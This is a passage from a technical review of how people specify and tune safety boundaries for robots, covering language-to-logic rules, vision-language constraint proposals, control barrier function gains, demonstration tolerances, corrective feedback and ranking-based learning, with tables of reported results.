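The translation has to settle what the sentence leaves open. Under the standard meaning of "until" in this logic, the fish must eventually reach the fridge, so a robot that touches neither item breaks the rule. Under a weaker meaning, the robot can leave both alone. The paper's examples use the standard meaning for one "don't do this before that" sentence and the weaker meaning for another. The system also has to match each word to an object on a fixed list, and in the paper's illustration "fridge" becomes "freezer".

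People who know temporal logic therefore check each formula before the robot uses it. To find out how much this matters, the researchers gave a simulated household robot one to five rules per task. Some rules covered only the order in which it could visit rooms, and others also covered objects. The table shows how often the robot finished the task and how often it kept the rules.

| Planner | Rooms: finished | Rooms: kept rules | Objects: finished | Objects: kept rules |
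| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in its instructions | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% is unsurprising, because a monitor with a correct formula could hardly fail when the simulator gave it the exact location of everything. The row for unchecked formulas is more relevant to end-users, who can't read temporal logic. Even that row may overstate how well the method would work for them, because experts in the logic wrote the original sentences. Yang, Raman and colleagues leave for future work a dialogue in which untrained people could confirm that the robot has interpreted their sentences correctly.

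The checked version has a clear advantage when there are many rules. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules per task, it followed all of them in every run. A planner with the same rules in its instructions followed them all in 34% of runs, and in none once there were more than five rules. When a rule contradicted the task itself, the safety chip stopped the robot, while the planners without it broke the rule. The researchers ran each task only twice and assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures.

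### Rules for a household

A correct rule can still fail to cover the way harm will happen. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot that has to move a lamp without damaging a glass pitcher, but the lamp's cord is caught around the pitcher's handle. If the robot checks only the distance between its arm and the pitcher, it can obey its rule and still drag the pitcher off the table. They suggest that if the robot can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle or ask the user before moving the lamp.

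Their second example is a cloth with paint on it. Somebody interrupts the robot while it is rinsing the cloth and later asks it to wipe a pale chair. A log entry of "cleaned" doesn't prove that the paint is gone. Tsai and colleagues would keep the restriction on the cloth until the robot has fresh evidence that this particular cloth is clean. The safety chip could track this kind of rule, but only if it receives correct information about whether the cloth is clean.

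Language also lets anyone in the house talk to the robot, so designers must decide who can change a rule. If the homeowner has closed a room to the robot and a guest asks it to fetch something from there, Tsai and colleagues would have the robot treat this as a request and leave the rule in place. Their position paper uses thought experiments to identify problems, but it provides no evidence that the proposed remedies work.

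People can't anticipate every hazard, and some researchers want the robot to identify the rest. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot only a general guideline, such as following pedestrian norms. A vision-language model proposes specific rules based on the camera image, using four relations: on, near, around and between. "Between" is useful for a row of traffic cones, where the robot could fit through the gaps but shouldn't. The software marks the corresponding areas on a map, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of them.

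In simulation, the system prevented 93% of the violations that the robot's controller was steering towards. A version that wrote its rules in advance, without seeing the surroundings, prevented 17%. On a real robot, 26 of 30 trials succeeded. In one failure the model proposed a rule that was too strict and blocked a safe route, and in the other three the system misplaced or missed something in the scene. None of the failures, simulated or real, happened because the robot crossed a correctly placed boundary, so the filter was reliable and most of the risk lay in understanding the scene. Speed was also a problem, as the model needed about 4 seconds per picture and recognised the hazard too late in some simulated failures.

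*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that stores constraints in an explicit collection. The system selects the constraints that apply before it plans a task, and adds new ones as it identifies them. In principle, a household could read and correct the collection, which isn't possible with rules encoded in a neural network.

### Showing the robot a bad outcome

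Some outcomes are easier to show than to describe. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues have a robot arm sweep small objects across a table with a brush. The user supplies a picture of the objects somewhere they shouldn't be, and a filter stops the robot from producing a similar scene.

The system needs a way to measure how similar a state is to the user's picture. It starts with a world model, a network that condenses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. Comparing the lists directly doesn't work well, because two pictures of the same table look much alike wherever the objects are. The researchers therefore trained a second network to convert the lists so that pictures with objects in nearly the same place get similar results. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two converted lists, which is 1 when they point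 the same way and falls as the angle grows. The failure set contains every state whose similarity to the user's picture is above a threshold.

The filter also has to predict which states will lead to failure. During training, the software repeatedly picks a random image from its recordings, treats it as the forbidden outcome and uses the world model to work out which actions avoid it. The filter therefore takes the forbidden image as an input, and the user can change that image without any retraining.

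### How similar is too similar?

Few people could say what cosine similarity is dangerous, so Agrawal and colleagues derive the threshold from labelled examples. They use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold to catch a chosen share of failures.

Suppose someone has labelled 99 pairs of pictures as showing the same failure, and is willing to miss 10% of failures. The software ranks the pairs from most to least similar and uses the similarity of the 90th pair as the threshold, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that similarity is 0.6, the robot treats any scene with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the user's picture as a failure.

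If a new failure pair comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the pairs are ranked by score. In 90 of those places its score is no higher than the threshold, so the system recognises it at least 90% of the time.

A stricter target makes the failure set larger. With 99 labelled pairs, the threshold for a 1% miss rate is the 99th smallest score, which is the highest. A 0.5% miss rate would require a 100th score, so the person would need at least 199 labelled pairs. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a threshold loose enough to count every scene as a failure would also satisfy it.

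The researchers tested the calibration on a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. They labelled two pictures as the same failure if the car's positions were within a chosen radius of each other, and did this for three radii. The last column gives the share of runs in which the car stayed out of the true failure set.

| Radius used for labels | Average closest approach | Runs without failure |
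| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m | 0.377 m | 90.8% |
| 0.4 m | 0.477 m | 88.0% |
| 0.5 m | 0.569 m | 92.4% |

The calibration did adjust distance, with a larger radius keeping the car farther away on average. But the car still entered the forbidden area in roughly one run in ten, even though every run started from a state in which it could have avoided the area. With the 0.5 m radius, the permitted miss rate was 0.5%, yet 7.6% of runs failed.

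The guarantee covers only the similarity score, so these figures don't contradict it. The filter has to learn separately which states lead to failure and how to steer away from them, and it makes mistakes in both. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration doesn't cover these errors and assume they are marginal. But an error rate of 7.6% is hard to call marginal if the thing to avoid is a person. The filter's flexibility doesn't seem to cause the errors, since a filter trained for one fixed area kept the car safe in 90.8% of runs.

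On the real arm, the researchers recorded 30 sweeps that pushed objects towards the place shown in a picture, then replayed the same commands with the filter on. The objects came within the threshold distance less than 2% of the time. Three filters trained for fixed regions did worse, and none reacted to a forbidden place between two of their regions. Lowering the permitted miss rate from 10% to 1% made the arm keep the objects farther away, so this rate can also control how cautious the arm is.

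The experiments used distances between cars, or between objects on the table, in place of a person's opinion of what counts as the same failure. No end-user judged any of these pictures. The user's picture also has to resemble images from the training data, which for the robot arm came from 1,300 recorded movements.

A picture doesn't show what the user objects to, either. Someone who supplies a photograph of a tipped cup beside a laptop may object to the spill, the cup's position or both. In the sweeping task, the researchers had already chosen position as the relevant feature and trained the similarity measure accordingly, so a user who objected to something else would get a filter based on the wrong feature.

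### When the robot misunderstands

A vague sentence can make the robot too cautious, as when "exercise station" ruled out most of a room. The user will probably notice that the robot has stopped going there. It's harder to notice when the vision-language model fails to find the object at all, because no box appears, the map stays the same and the robot behaves as it did before the instruction.

The robot could address this by showing the user the region it has identified. Sprute and colleagues' tablet did this for hand-drawn zones, and most of the people in Hudspeth and colleagues' study wanted to see the robot drive round the zone they had marked. Santos and colleagues describe no such step. This check matters more for a spoken boundary than a drawn one, because the person never specified an outline and so can't assume that the robot has the right one. A display with draggable corners would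 let the user describe a region quickly in a sentence and then adjust it as precisely as if they had drawn it.

The robot can also check whether a request resembles anything it has learned. In *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people supply demonstrations paired with short descriptions. When a new request arrives, a language model splits it into steps, and the software compares each step with the descriptions before the robot moves. This can catch unfamiliar requests, but probably not every misunderstanding, since "put the cup near the laptop" and "don't put the cup near the laptop" share nearly all their words. In this system, the request sets the goal but not the boundary, which comes from the demonstrations and is the same for every task.

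A robot may find the right object but keep the wrong distance from it. If a person says "keep away from the rug", Santos and colleagues' system forbids the rug, and the filter adds only the room the robot needs to avoid driving onto it. Someone who wanted another half metre would have to say so, but a model that draws boxes around objects cannot turn "half a metre" into a margin.

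## How can a user adjust a boundary that the robot already has?

Someone who wants the coffee arm to keep another half metre away can change a number in the existing boundary instead of teaching the arm a new one. But people who ask a robot to be more careful may want it to stop farther away or to approach more slowly, and these depend on different numbers.

### Stopping farther away, or approaching more slowly

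A safety filter can limit the coffee arm's speed towards a person to a(d − d0), where d is the arm's distance from the person, d0 is the minimum distance the person has chosen, and a is the response gain. This is the control barrier function (CBF) condition with h = d − d0, and it suits an arm that can change its speed almost at once.

With d = 1.5 m, d0 = 0.5 m and a = 1 per second, the limit is 1 m/s. Halving the gain reduces it to 0.5 m/s, and so does raising d0 to 1 m. At that moment nobody could tell the two changes apart, but the difference appears as the arm gets closer:

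| Distance to the person | Original setting | Gain halved | d0 raised to 1 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s | stop |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.15 m/s | back away at 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | stop | stop | back away at 0.5 m/s |

With half the gain, the arm still brings the cup to 50 cm but takes longer. With the larger d0, it stops a metre away, where the person may not be able to reach the cup. The last column also shows a risk of changing d0 during a task. If the arm is 80 cm away when somebody raises d0 to 1 m, it is then on the wrong side of the boundary and has to retreat, perhaps just as the person reaches for the cup.

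A single "caution" slider hides this difference. If the slider changes d0, a person who only wants the arm to move less abruptly will put the coffee out of reach. If it changes the gain, a person who wants the arm to stay farther away will get a slower arm that comes just as close. Two sliders, labelled "how close?" and "how gently?", would avoid both mistakes.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the gain as the share of the remaining margin that a robot may use up in one control step. With a share of 1, the filter intervenes only when the next action would cross the boundary. With a share near 0, it intervenes early and slows the robot gradually, although the safe set is the same in both cases.

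In theory, then, users could choose any gain without moving the boundary, but a real arm can't brake arbitrarily hard. The coffee arm needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s. With a gain of 5 per second, the filter doesn't begin to slow the arm until it is 20 cm from the boundary, so it overshoots by 5 cm. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports a related problem in simulations of a humanoid robot. In one version of its filter, gains up to 30 per second led to no collisions, but at 35 and above the commands jittered near the boundary and some collisions returned. An engineer should therefore set the slider's range.

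Even an interface with two sliders leaves out most of the settings an engineer tunes. The drone filter in *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) has seven parameters. An engineer first tunes the drone's low-level flight controllers, then separate gains for acceleration and velocity, and finally a filter that removes leftover oscillations. A user has no reason to adjust the oscillation filter, but could sensibly choose how early the drone slows down.

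Some dials have no obvious physical unit. In *AnySafe*, for example, changing the permitted miss rate from 10% to 1% moves the boundary, but the user can't tell by how many centimetres. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a similar dial for warnings. People watch the robot and stop each run when it becomes unsafe, and the user then chooses what share of future failures the system should flag. This share is easier to understand than a gain, but the user still can't tell from it where the warnings will occur.

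### Adjusting a warning by feel

Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, set the gains for a remotely controlled drone using operators' judgements, such as whether a warning felt too weak. Few people can say what gain they want, but they may be able to make these judgements. The operator steers the drone with a stylus. A CBF filter calculates the safe acceleration closest to the one the operator requests, and the stylus pushes back against the operator's hand with a force proportional to the difference.

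The drone still follows the operator's command, not the filter's, so the operator can push through the force and fly into a wall. Zhang and Tron's method therefore personalises a warning rather than an enforced limit.

Each obstacle, or group of similar obstacles, has two gains. One, k₁, multiplies the distance left before a fixed minimum clearance, and the other, k₂, multiplies the speed of approach. For a drone that flies straight at a wall at speed v with a distance h left, the filter allows an acceleration of at most k₁h − k₂v. Suppose the drone is approaching at 1 m/s and the operator asks for another 1 m/s². With made-up gains, the differences that the operator would feel as force are:

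| Gains | 2 m left | 1 m left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k₁ = 1, k₂ = 2 (original) | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| k₁ = 0.5, k₂ = 2 | 2 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| k₁ = 1, k₂ = 3 | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

Either of the new pairs would double the force at 2 m. At 1 m, one pair raises the force by a quarter and the other by half, so a second edit there would show which pair the operator wants.

The operator makes these edits after the flight, while replaying the recording with the drone's camera view and feeling the original forces through the stylus. At a few moments they make the force stronger or weaker, without changing its direction. A Gaussian process then fills in the moments between the edits, returning to the original force where there are no edits nearby. The operator can choose how far in time each edit spreads, for instance to treat a car differently from the trees beside it. Finally, the software calculates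 how each force would change if a gain changed slightly, and adjusts the gains until the forces match the edited ones as closely as possible.

An edit multiplies the recorded force, so it can't add a warning at a moment when that force was zero. An operator who wants to feel the wall sooner can only strengthen the earliest warnings and hope that the new gains also make them start earlier.

Zhang and Tron tested the method on one recorded session with a simulated drone, using 358 moments when the original filter produced a force. The table shows the mismatch between the filter's forces and those the operator wanted, in the units of the recording.

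| Gains | Average error | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| One learned pair for everything | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Separate pairs for the two most relevant kinds of object | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The squared error fell by 23% and the average error by 17%, so most of the mismatch remained. Two numbers per kind of object can't reproduce edits that vary from moment to moment. The test also used the same moments the system had learned the gains from, so it doesn't show how well the gains would suit a new flight.

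In a test with a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, no force near a second and a weaker force near a third. The forces on the next flight followed that pattern. Zhang and Tron present this as a demonstration because no pilot can fly exactly the same route twice. They don't report how many people did the editing, and they leave a user study for later.

At the second obstacle, the operator removed the force, which only warns the pilot, even though the drone could still hit the object. That may be reasonable for a skilled pilot who finds the warning distracting, but another pilot using the same settings would get no warning there. If the filter controlled the motors directly, the edits would still not change the minimum clearance, only how early and how strongly the filter intervened. The guarantee would then depend on whether the drone could brake as hard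 as the new gains required.

### A tolerance around a demonstration

People can also adjust how far a robot may stray from a motion they have shown it. This is useful because a robot that learns from a few demonstrations often drifts off the path and has no examples of how to return. It could practise on its own, but near a tight fit it would keep hitting things, and someone would have to reset the scene each time.

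*Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (Oh, Murooka and colleagues, 2025) presents SART, a method in which a person sets the space in which the robot can practice. The person steers the arm through the task once and resets the scene, while a depth camera on the arm's wrist records the surroundings in three dimensions. The person then steps through the path on a screen and puts a sphere around each important point, using the keyboard to resize it until it fills the free space without touching anything. Spheres can be large in open air but have to be small at the mouth of a hole.

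The robot then makes its own examples. It starts where the demonstrated path leaves a sphere, moves in a straight line to a random point on the sphere's surface, and records the motion. The reversed recording shows how to return to the path, and the software adds the rest of the demonstration to the end.

The researchers compared SART with behaviour cloning from human demonstrations and with a version of an earlier method that puts a 2 cm sphere around every point. All three had the same number of training examples, 40 in simulation and 30 on the real arm, but for SART and the fixed spheres a person had supplied only one of them. The success rates were:

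| Task | Human demonstrations | Fixed 2 cm spheres | SART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peg in hole (simulated) | 28% | 41% | 89% |
| Opening a door (simulated) | 58% | 0% | 88% |
| Opening a lid (simulated) | 31% | 0% | 83% |
| Picking up a toolbox (simulated) | 8% | 2% | 67% |
| Placing a bottle (real) | 67% | 53% | 80% |
| Closing a lid (real) | 60% | 43% | 93% |

Over all the test runs, SART succeeded 82% of the time and behaviour cloning 36%. The large gap between SART and the earlier method, which uses fixed spheres, comes only partly from the human's choice of radius. The earlier method also sends the robot back to the centre of each sphere, which can mean moving backwards along the path. When Oh and colleagues made SART do the same, its success rate fell significantly.

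A different test gives better evidence for the person's boundary. When the researchers had the robot rejoin the path twice as far from the sphere's centre, outside the space the person had checked, it often collided.

Setting the spheres took little time. To build a set of 100 simulated examples, a person spent about 46 seconds on the demonstration and the spheres, compared with 30.5 minutes to demonstrate every example by hand. For 30 examples on the real arm, the person spent 54 seconds instead of 11.5 minutes. The robot needed another 17 minutes in simulation and 4.5 minutes on the real arm to collect its examples. But Oh and colleagues describe their demonstrators as experts, and a beginner might take longer to judge whether a sphere is clear of the hole's edge.

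The spheres also apply only while the robot collects examples, and no filter keeps it inside them once it has learned the task. They limit only the gripper's position, so the annotator has to leave room for the rest of the arm and whatever the gripper is holding.

### Editing limits in the room

If the surroundings change after the robot has learned a task, new demonstrations may be unnecessary. Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *ARC-LfD*, let a person wearing a HoloLens headset add limits to a learned motion and see the result before the arm moves. The robot learns the motion from demonstrations, but the person makes the limits from three templates:

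- a horizontal plane that the robot's hand must stay above or below
- a cone that shows how far the hand may tilt
- an upright cylinder that the hand must stay inside, for example while it pours over a bowl

The cone lets the user see and set a tilt limit, and each limit can apply to just one part of the motion.

The headset shows the learned motion as a row of virtual robot hands along the path. Any hand that breaks a limit turns red. When the user changes a limit and sends it to the robot, the software samples possible positions from the range it learned for each stage of the task, discards those that break the new limit and learns a new range from the rest. The headset then shows the new motion, and the user can approve it or make another change.

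This works only if the demonstrations varied enough to leave some acceptable positions. In one of the three test cases, the arm had to put a block into a crate that stood either upright or on its side. The researchers had demonstrated the task with the block at various angles, so a tilt limit could select the right one. In the other two, a height limit took the arm over a newly added stack of foam, and a cylindrical limit moved the pouring motion to a bowl's new position. An edit took about two minutes on average, from viewing the original motion to approving the new one. A member of the research team played the user in all three cases, so the tests show that the system works but not that a newcomer could use it.

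The preview shows one randomly chosen position for each stage, and the next run may use others. The limits apply to these positions, and a motion planner fills in the path between them. The arm could therefore pass below the plane while moving between two hand positions that are both above it, unless the planner also checks the plane.

*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which 17 people steered a legged robot with a headset and with a handheld controller. The headset was more immersive, but the controller was faster and took less effort. Steering differs from setting a boundary, where it helps to see the shape in place, but the result is a reason to compare the two-minute edit with the same edit on an ordinary screen.

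### Corrections that rule out boundaries

A user can also adjust a boundary by nudging the robot whenever it seems about to make a mistake. Researchers have mostly used such corrections to learn a reward, a score for how good a motion is. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reviews several of these methods and adds one in which the user moves objects in the scene instead of nudging the robot. But a reward, like ReQueST's single score, lets the robot trade safety for progress.

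In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learn the boundary itself. The person only has to indicate a direction, such as "left", not a distance. The robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead, under a safety constraint that is a weighted sum of features an engineer has chosen. The weights are unknown, and each set describes a different boundary.

With two weights, every possible boundary is a point on a square. The robot starts with the boundary at the centre. When the person corrects it, the software draws two conclusions:

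1. The correction was an improvement. Some boundaries would make it a mistake, and they all lie on one side of a straight line through the robot's current guess, so the software cuts off that side.
2. The robot's plan was still safe, because a correction after a crash would be pointless. This gives a second line, which cuts off every boundary that the plan would already have violated.

The remaining polygon is smaller and should still contain the boundary the person has in mind. The software makes its next guess from the middle of that polygon, because if it guessed near a corner, the next line might cut off only a small piece. Xie and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside, which guarantees that each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of weights, so at least half when there are two weights.

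The number of corrections is therefore at most ln(V/B) / ln(r/(r − 1)), rounded up, where V is the volume of the starting region and B is the volume of the ball of acceptable answers. In a simulated pendulum task with two weights (r = 2), the starting region was a square with sides of 8, and the acceptable answers filled a circle with a radius of 0.02. The square is about 51,000 times as large as the circle, so the limit is 16 corrections. (Xie and colleagues give 17.28 because they leave out π.) In 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed 11.8 on average. A method that also used the size of each correction needed 240.

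The upper limit on the number of corrections rises with the number of weights, because each correction may remove a smaller share. For a simulated arm with five weights, the formula gives a limit of 69 corrections, but the method needed only 25 to 30.

Fifteen university students then tried the method. In two simulated games, they used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to put its gripper through a narrow slot. Afterwards, they pushed a real arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving past it. The researchers sealed the watering pot during the lessons so that the students could demonstrate a spill without spilling water.

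| Task | Successful trials | Corrections per successful trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Gripper through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring on the real arm | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These results are good, given that people gave only directions and made few corrections. But a pouring trial counted as a success if more than 50 g of water ended up in the sink, so a successful trial could still include spills.

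Most of the failures came from wrong corrections. In one, a participant pressed "up" early on when the drone needed to go lower, and later corrections didn't fix the problem. Because the cuts are permanent, one wrong correction can remove the right boundary. The ceiling on the number of corrections assumes no such mistakes. Xie and colleagues suggest making the cuts less strict or screening out doubtful corrections. An undo button that restored the last piece cut off would also help when people notice their mistake.

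The software can also detect when the person's boundary was never in the starting region. Its guesses then drift towards the region's edge, so the engineer can infer that the region was too small or the features were wrong.

Even a successful lesson may teach only part of a boundary. The drone's targets were all above the gate, so it kept flying too high and people corrected it near the top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one. By the end of the lesson, the user will have watched the drone fly through the gate six times in a row, but Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if given a target below the gate.

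### What a display has to show

To make an informed adjustment, a user needs to see where the robot may not go, how early it will start to react and what it will now do differently. For the coffee arm, the first two could be rings on the desk around the person. With a top speed of 1 m/s and the settings from earlier, the rings would be:

| Setting | Inner ring: the arm stops | Outer ring: the arm starts to slow |
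| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Gain halved | 0.5 m | 2.5 m |
| d0 raised to 1 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |

If the display drew only the inner ring, a user who halved the gain would see no change at all.

The user also needs a preview of the new motion beside the old one, with a clear warning if the cup will end up out of reach, because rings don't show whether the arm can still do its job. Luebbers and colleagues cite two studies that support such previews. In one, people worked more efficiently and felt more comfortable around flying robots when a headset showed the robots' paths. In the other, people spotted an arm's upcoming collisions faster and more accurately.

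The preview has to use the same settings as the robot. In Zhang and Tron's system, the operator can feel the edited force before the software learns the gains, but the learned gains reproduce that force only roughly. The operator should therefore also feel the force that the learned gains produce before accepting it. A drive round the zone, as in Hudspeth and colleagues' study, would meet this requirement because it uses the robot itself.

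A display should also mark the parts of a boundary for which the robot has no evidence. Xie and colleagues knew the real gate's position, so they could plot the drone's learned boundary over it and see that the bottom edge was missing. A household robot wouldn't have a true boundary to compare with, but it could shade the areas where nobody has corrected it.

No study here asked people to predict what a robot would do after they had changed a setting. A simple way to test a display would be to have a person move the slider and point to where they think the arm will stop, and then run the arm. People who fail this test might still recognise the behaviour they want, so they could watch the arm move under two settings and pick the one they prefer.

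## What can ranking queries teach a robot about safety?

In a ranking query, a person orders two or more robot behaviours, for example by watching the coffee arm move under two settings and picking one. They don't need to know what a response gain is or what distance they want in centimetres. However, a ranking can show that one motion is safer than another without showing whether either is safe enough.

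### From answers to scores

Most methods that learn from rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every behaviour a score. If behaviour A has score a and behaviour B has score b, the probability that a person picks A is:

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows for people sometimes contradicting themselves, mostly when two behaviours are about equally good. The software searches for the scores that make the person's answers as likely as possible.

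Suppose the arm carries a cup past a seated person three times, coming within 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 m of them. Over many repetitions, the person says the 0.5 m pass feels safer than the 0.2 m pass 88% of the time, and the 0.9 m pass safer than the 0.5 m pass 73% of the time. Scores of 1, 3 and 4 for the three passes, in order of increasing distance, fit these answers.

The wording of the question can change the ranking. Someone who wants to reach the cup may prefer the 0.5 m pass while agreeing that the 0.9 m pass feels safer.

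### Why rankings have no zero point

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the software adds the same number c to both, the formula becomes e^(a + c) / (e^(a + c) + e^(b + c)). The factor e^c cancels, and the probability is the same as before. So the answers that fit scores of 1, 3 and 4 fit many other sets equally well. Here is what happens if the robot treats every pass with a positive score as safe:

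| Added to each score | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.9 m | Passes that count as safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | all three |
| −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 m and 0.9 m |
| −3.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 m only |
| −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 | none |

All four rows predict the same answers. Someone who is comfortable at 0.2 m and someone who is frightened at 0.9 m could rank the passes identically, as long as both feel safer with more distance. Asking about a hundred more distances would give a finer ranking, but it still wouldn't show where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

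The problem also arises outside robotics. Bockenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, points out that comparisons can reveal which of two items a person likes more, but not whether the person likes either. An engineer who forgets this might treat a fitted score of zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. If the software sets the average score to zero, some passes will then always count as unsafe, even for a person who was happy with all of them.

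### Where the boundary can come from

The simplest remedy is to also ask for an ordinal label, a grade on a fixed scale that a person gives to one behaviour on its own. If the person calls the 0.5 m pass safe and the 0.2 m pass unsafe, only the second row of the table is consistent with both labels. The rankings then extend these labels to other passes, because any pass the person ranks as safer than the 0.5 m pass must also be safe.

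*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) fits both comparisons between runs and safety labels with one formula. It treats a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run that is exactly at the limit. If that run has score t, the probability that a person calls a run with score s safe is 1 / (1 + e^(t − s)).

A known task reward can also supply the missing point. Suppose the passes at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 m take 5, 7 and 9 seconds, and the reward subtracts one point per second. The person ranks the 0.5 m pass first, the 0.9 m pass second and the 0.2 m pass last. The 0.2 m pass ranks below one that takes 4 seconds longer, so it must carry an additional penalty of more than 4 points. Time alone explains the order of the other two, so they may carry no additional penalty. This reasoning fails if the robot has the wrong reward, as does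 Chou and colleagues' reasoning about detours.

Alternatively, the person can demonstrate one point on the boundary, for instance by holding their arm as close to the paused robot as they would accept. This demonstration replaces the imaginary run, and the person can rank new passes against it. But the whole boundary depends on this demonstration, so a careless one shifts all of it.

### Tuning a four-legged robot's safety filter

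*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) combined comparisons with safety labels to tune a safety filter for a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The robot had to walk between obstacles that it located with its own cameras. The filter used a control barrier function (CBF) with four adjustable numbers. One set the response gain, one added a margin for disturbances such as legs that don't quite produce the commanded speed, and two added margins for errors in the obstacles' measured positions.

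Theory gives values for the measurement margins that guarantee safety, but they assume the worst possible errors. With such values, the simulated robot stayed safe and failed to make progress towards its goal. The researchers therefore let a user's answers choose the settings, from about 13,000 combinations. Each round went as follows:

1. The robot tried three settings.
2. The user compared the runs for performance and labelled them safe or unsafe.
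3. A Gaussian process turned all the answers so far into an estimated score for each candidate setting, with a measure of uncertainty. To keep the calculation manageable, the candidates were the settings already tried and those near a random line through the best one.
4. The software discarded candidates unless their estimated score was at least half a standard deviation above the threshold for "safe".
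5. It drew three plausible versions of the user's scores from the model and picked the best remaining setting under each, which gave the settings for the next round.

The user went through 30 rounds in simulation, where the researchers shifted the measured obstacle positions by 10 cm to imitate camera error. The real robot then continued from there, first in a laboratory and then on grass.

| Stage | Rounds | Runs | Preferred response gain | Preferred disturbance margin |
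| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 30 | 90 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Laboratory | 7 | 21 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Grass | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0.1 |

That makes 120 runs, and 120 safety labels if the user graded every run. With the preferred settings, the robot passed between the obstacles in simulation and in the laboratory, though the simulation had safety violations that Cosner and colleagues describe as minor. On the real robot, each stage ended when the user was satisfied. This is a good demonstration that the method works on hardware, but the paper gives no success rates and doesn't compare the result with an expert's manual tuning of the filter. The final gain of 5 was the highest value available, so the user might have preferred a higher one.

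The method combines the two kinds of answer in a single score for performance and safety, so every safe setting has to score higher than every unsafe one. I think this is a problem because a user could reasonably prefer a run in which the robot brushed past an obstacle and reached the goal to one in which it stood still. The model can only treat such answers as noise or adjust its scores to a compromise that fits neither kind of answer. Separate scores for performance and safety would avoid this.

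The user's answers also removed margins that the proof required, which Prabhakar and Billard's proposal would prevent. Cosner and colleagues consider the removal acceptable because the filter keeps some protection as long as all four numbers are above zero, so an "unsafe" setting is undesirable but not catastrophic. However, the range they searched included zero for all three margins, and the user's preferred setting in the laboratory had one margin at zero.

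### Gaits that people never want to repeat

The rule for discarding settings comes from earlier work with an exoskeleton. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used Atalante, a motorised frame that walks for people whose legs are paralysed. The goal was to map each user's preferences over the whole range of gaits, not just to find the best one, so users had to try some gaits that felt awful.

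Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits, out of 1,750 combinations of step length, step duration and two angles of the pelvis. They could say whether they preferred each gait to the previous one, and they graded every gait on a four-point scale:

- very bad: it feels unsafe, or so uncomfortable that the user never wants to repeat it
- bad: the user dislikes it but doesn't feel unsafe or uncomfortable
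- neutral: the user would be willing to try it again
- good: the user would be willing to walk this way for a long time

The researchers call the "very bad" gaits the region of avoidance. It combines hazard and discomfort, as the boundaries in Yang and colleagues' coffee study did. The software estimates a score for each gait and stops offering those that probably fall in this region.

How quickly the software excludes a gait depends on a number λ. A gait stays available if its estimated score plus λ standard deviations is above the threshold for "very bad". With a positive λ, the user may still have to try gaits that the software is unsure about, whereas a negative λ excludes them. In simulation, a λ of −0.45 reduced the number of very bad gaits, and the predictions for the remaining gaits were about as good as with no exclusion. The paper gives λ as +0.45 for the tests with people, which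 is less cautious. Unless that is a misprint, it's odd that the real users got less protection than the simulated ones.

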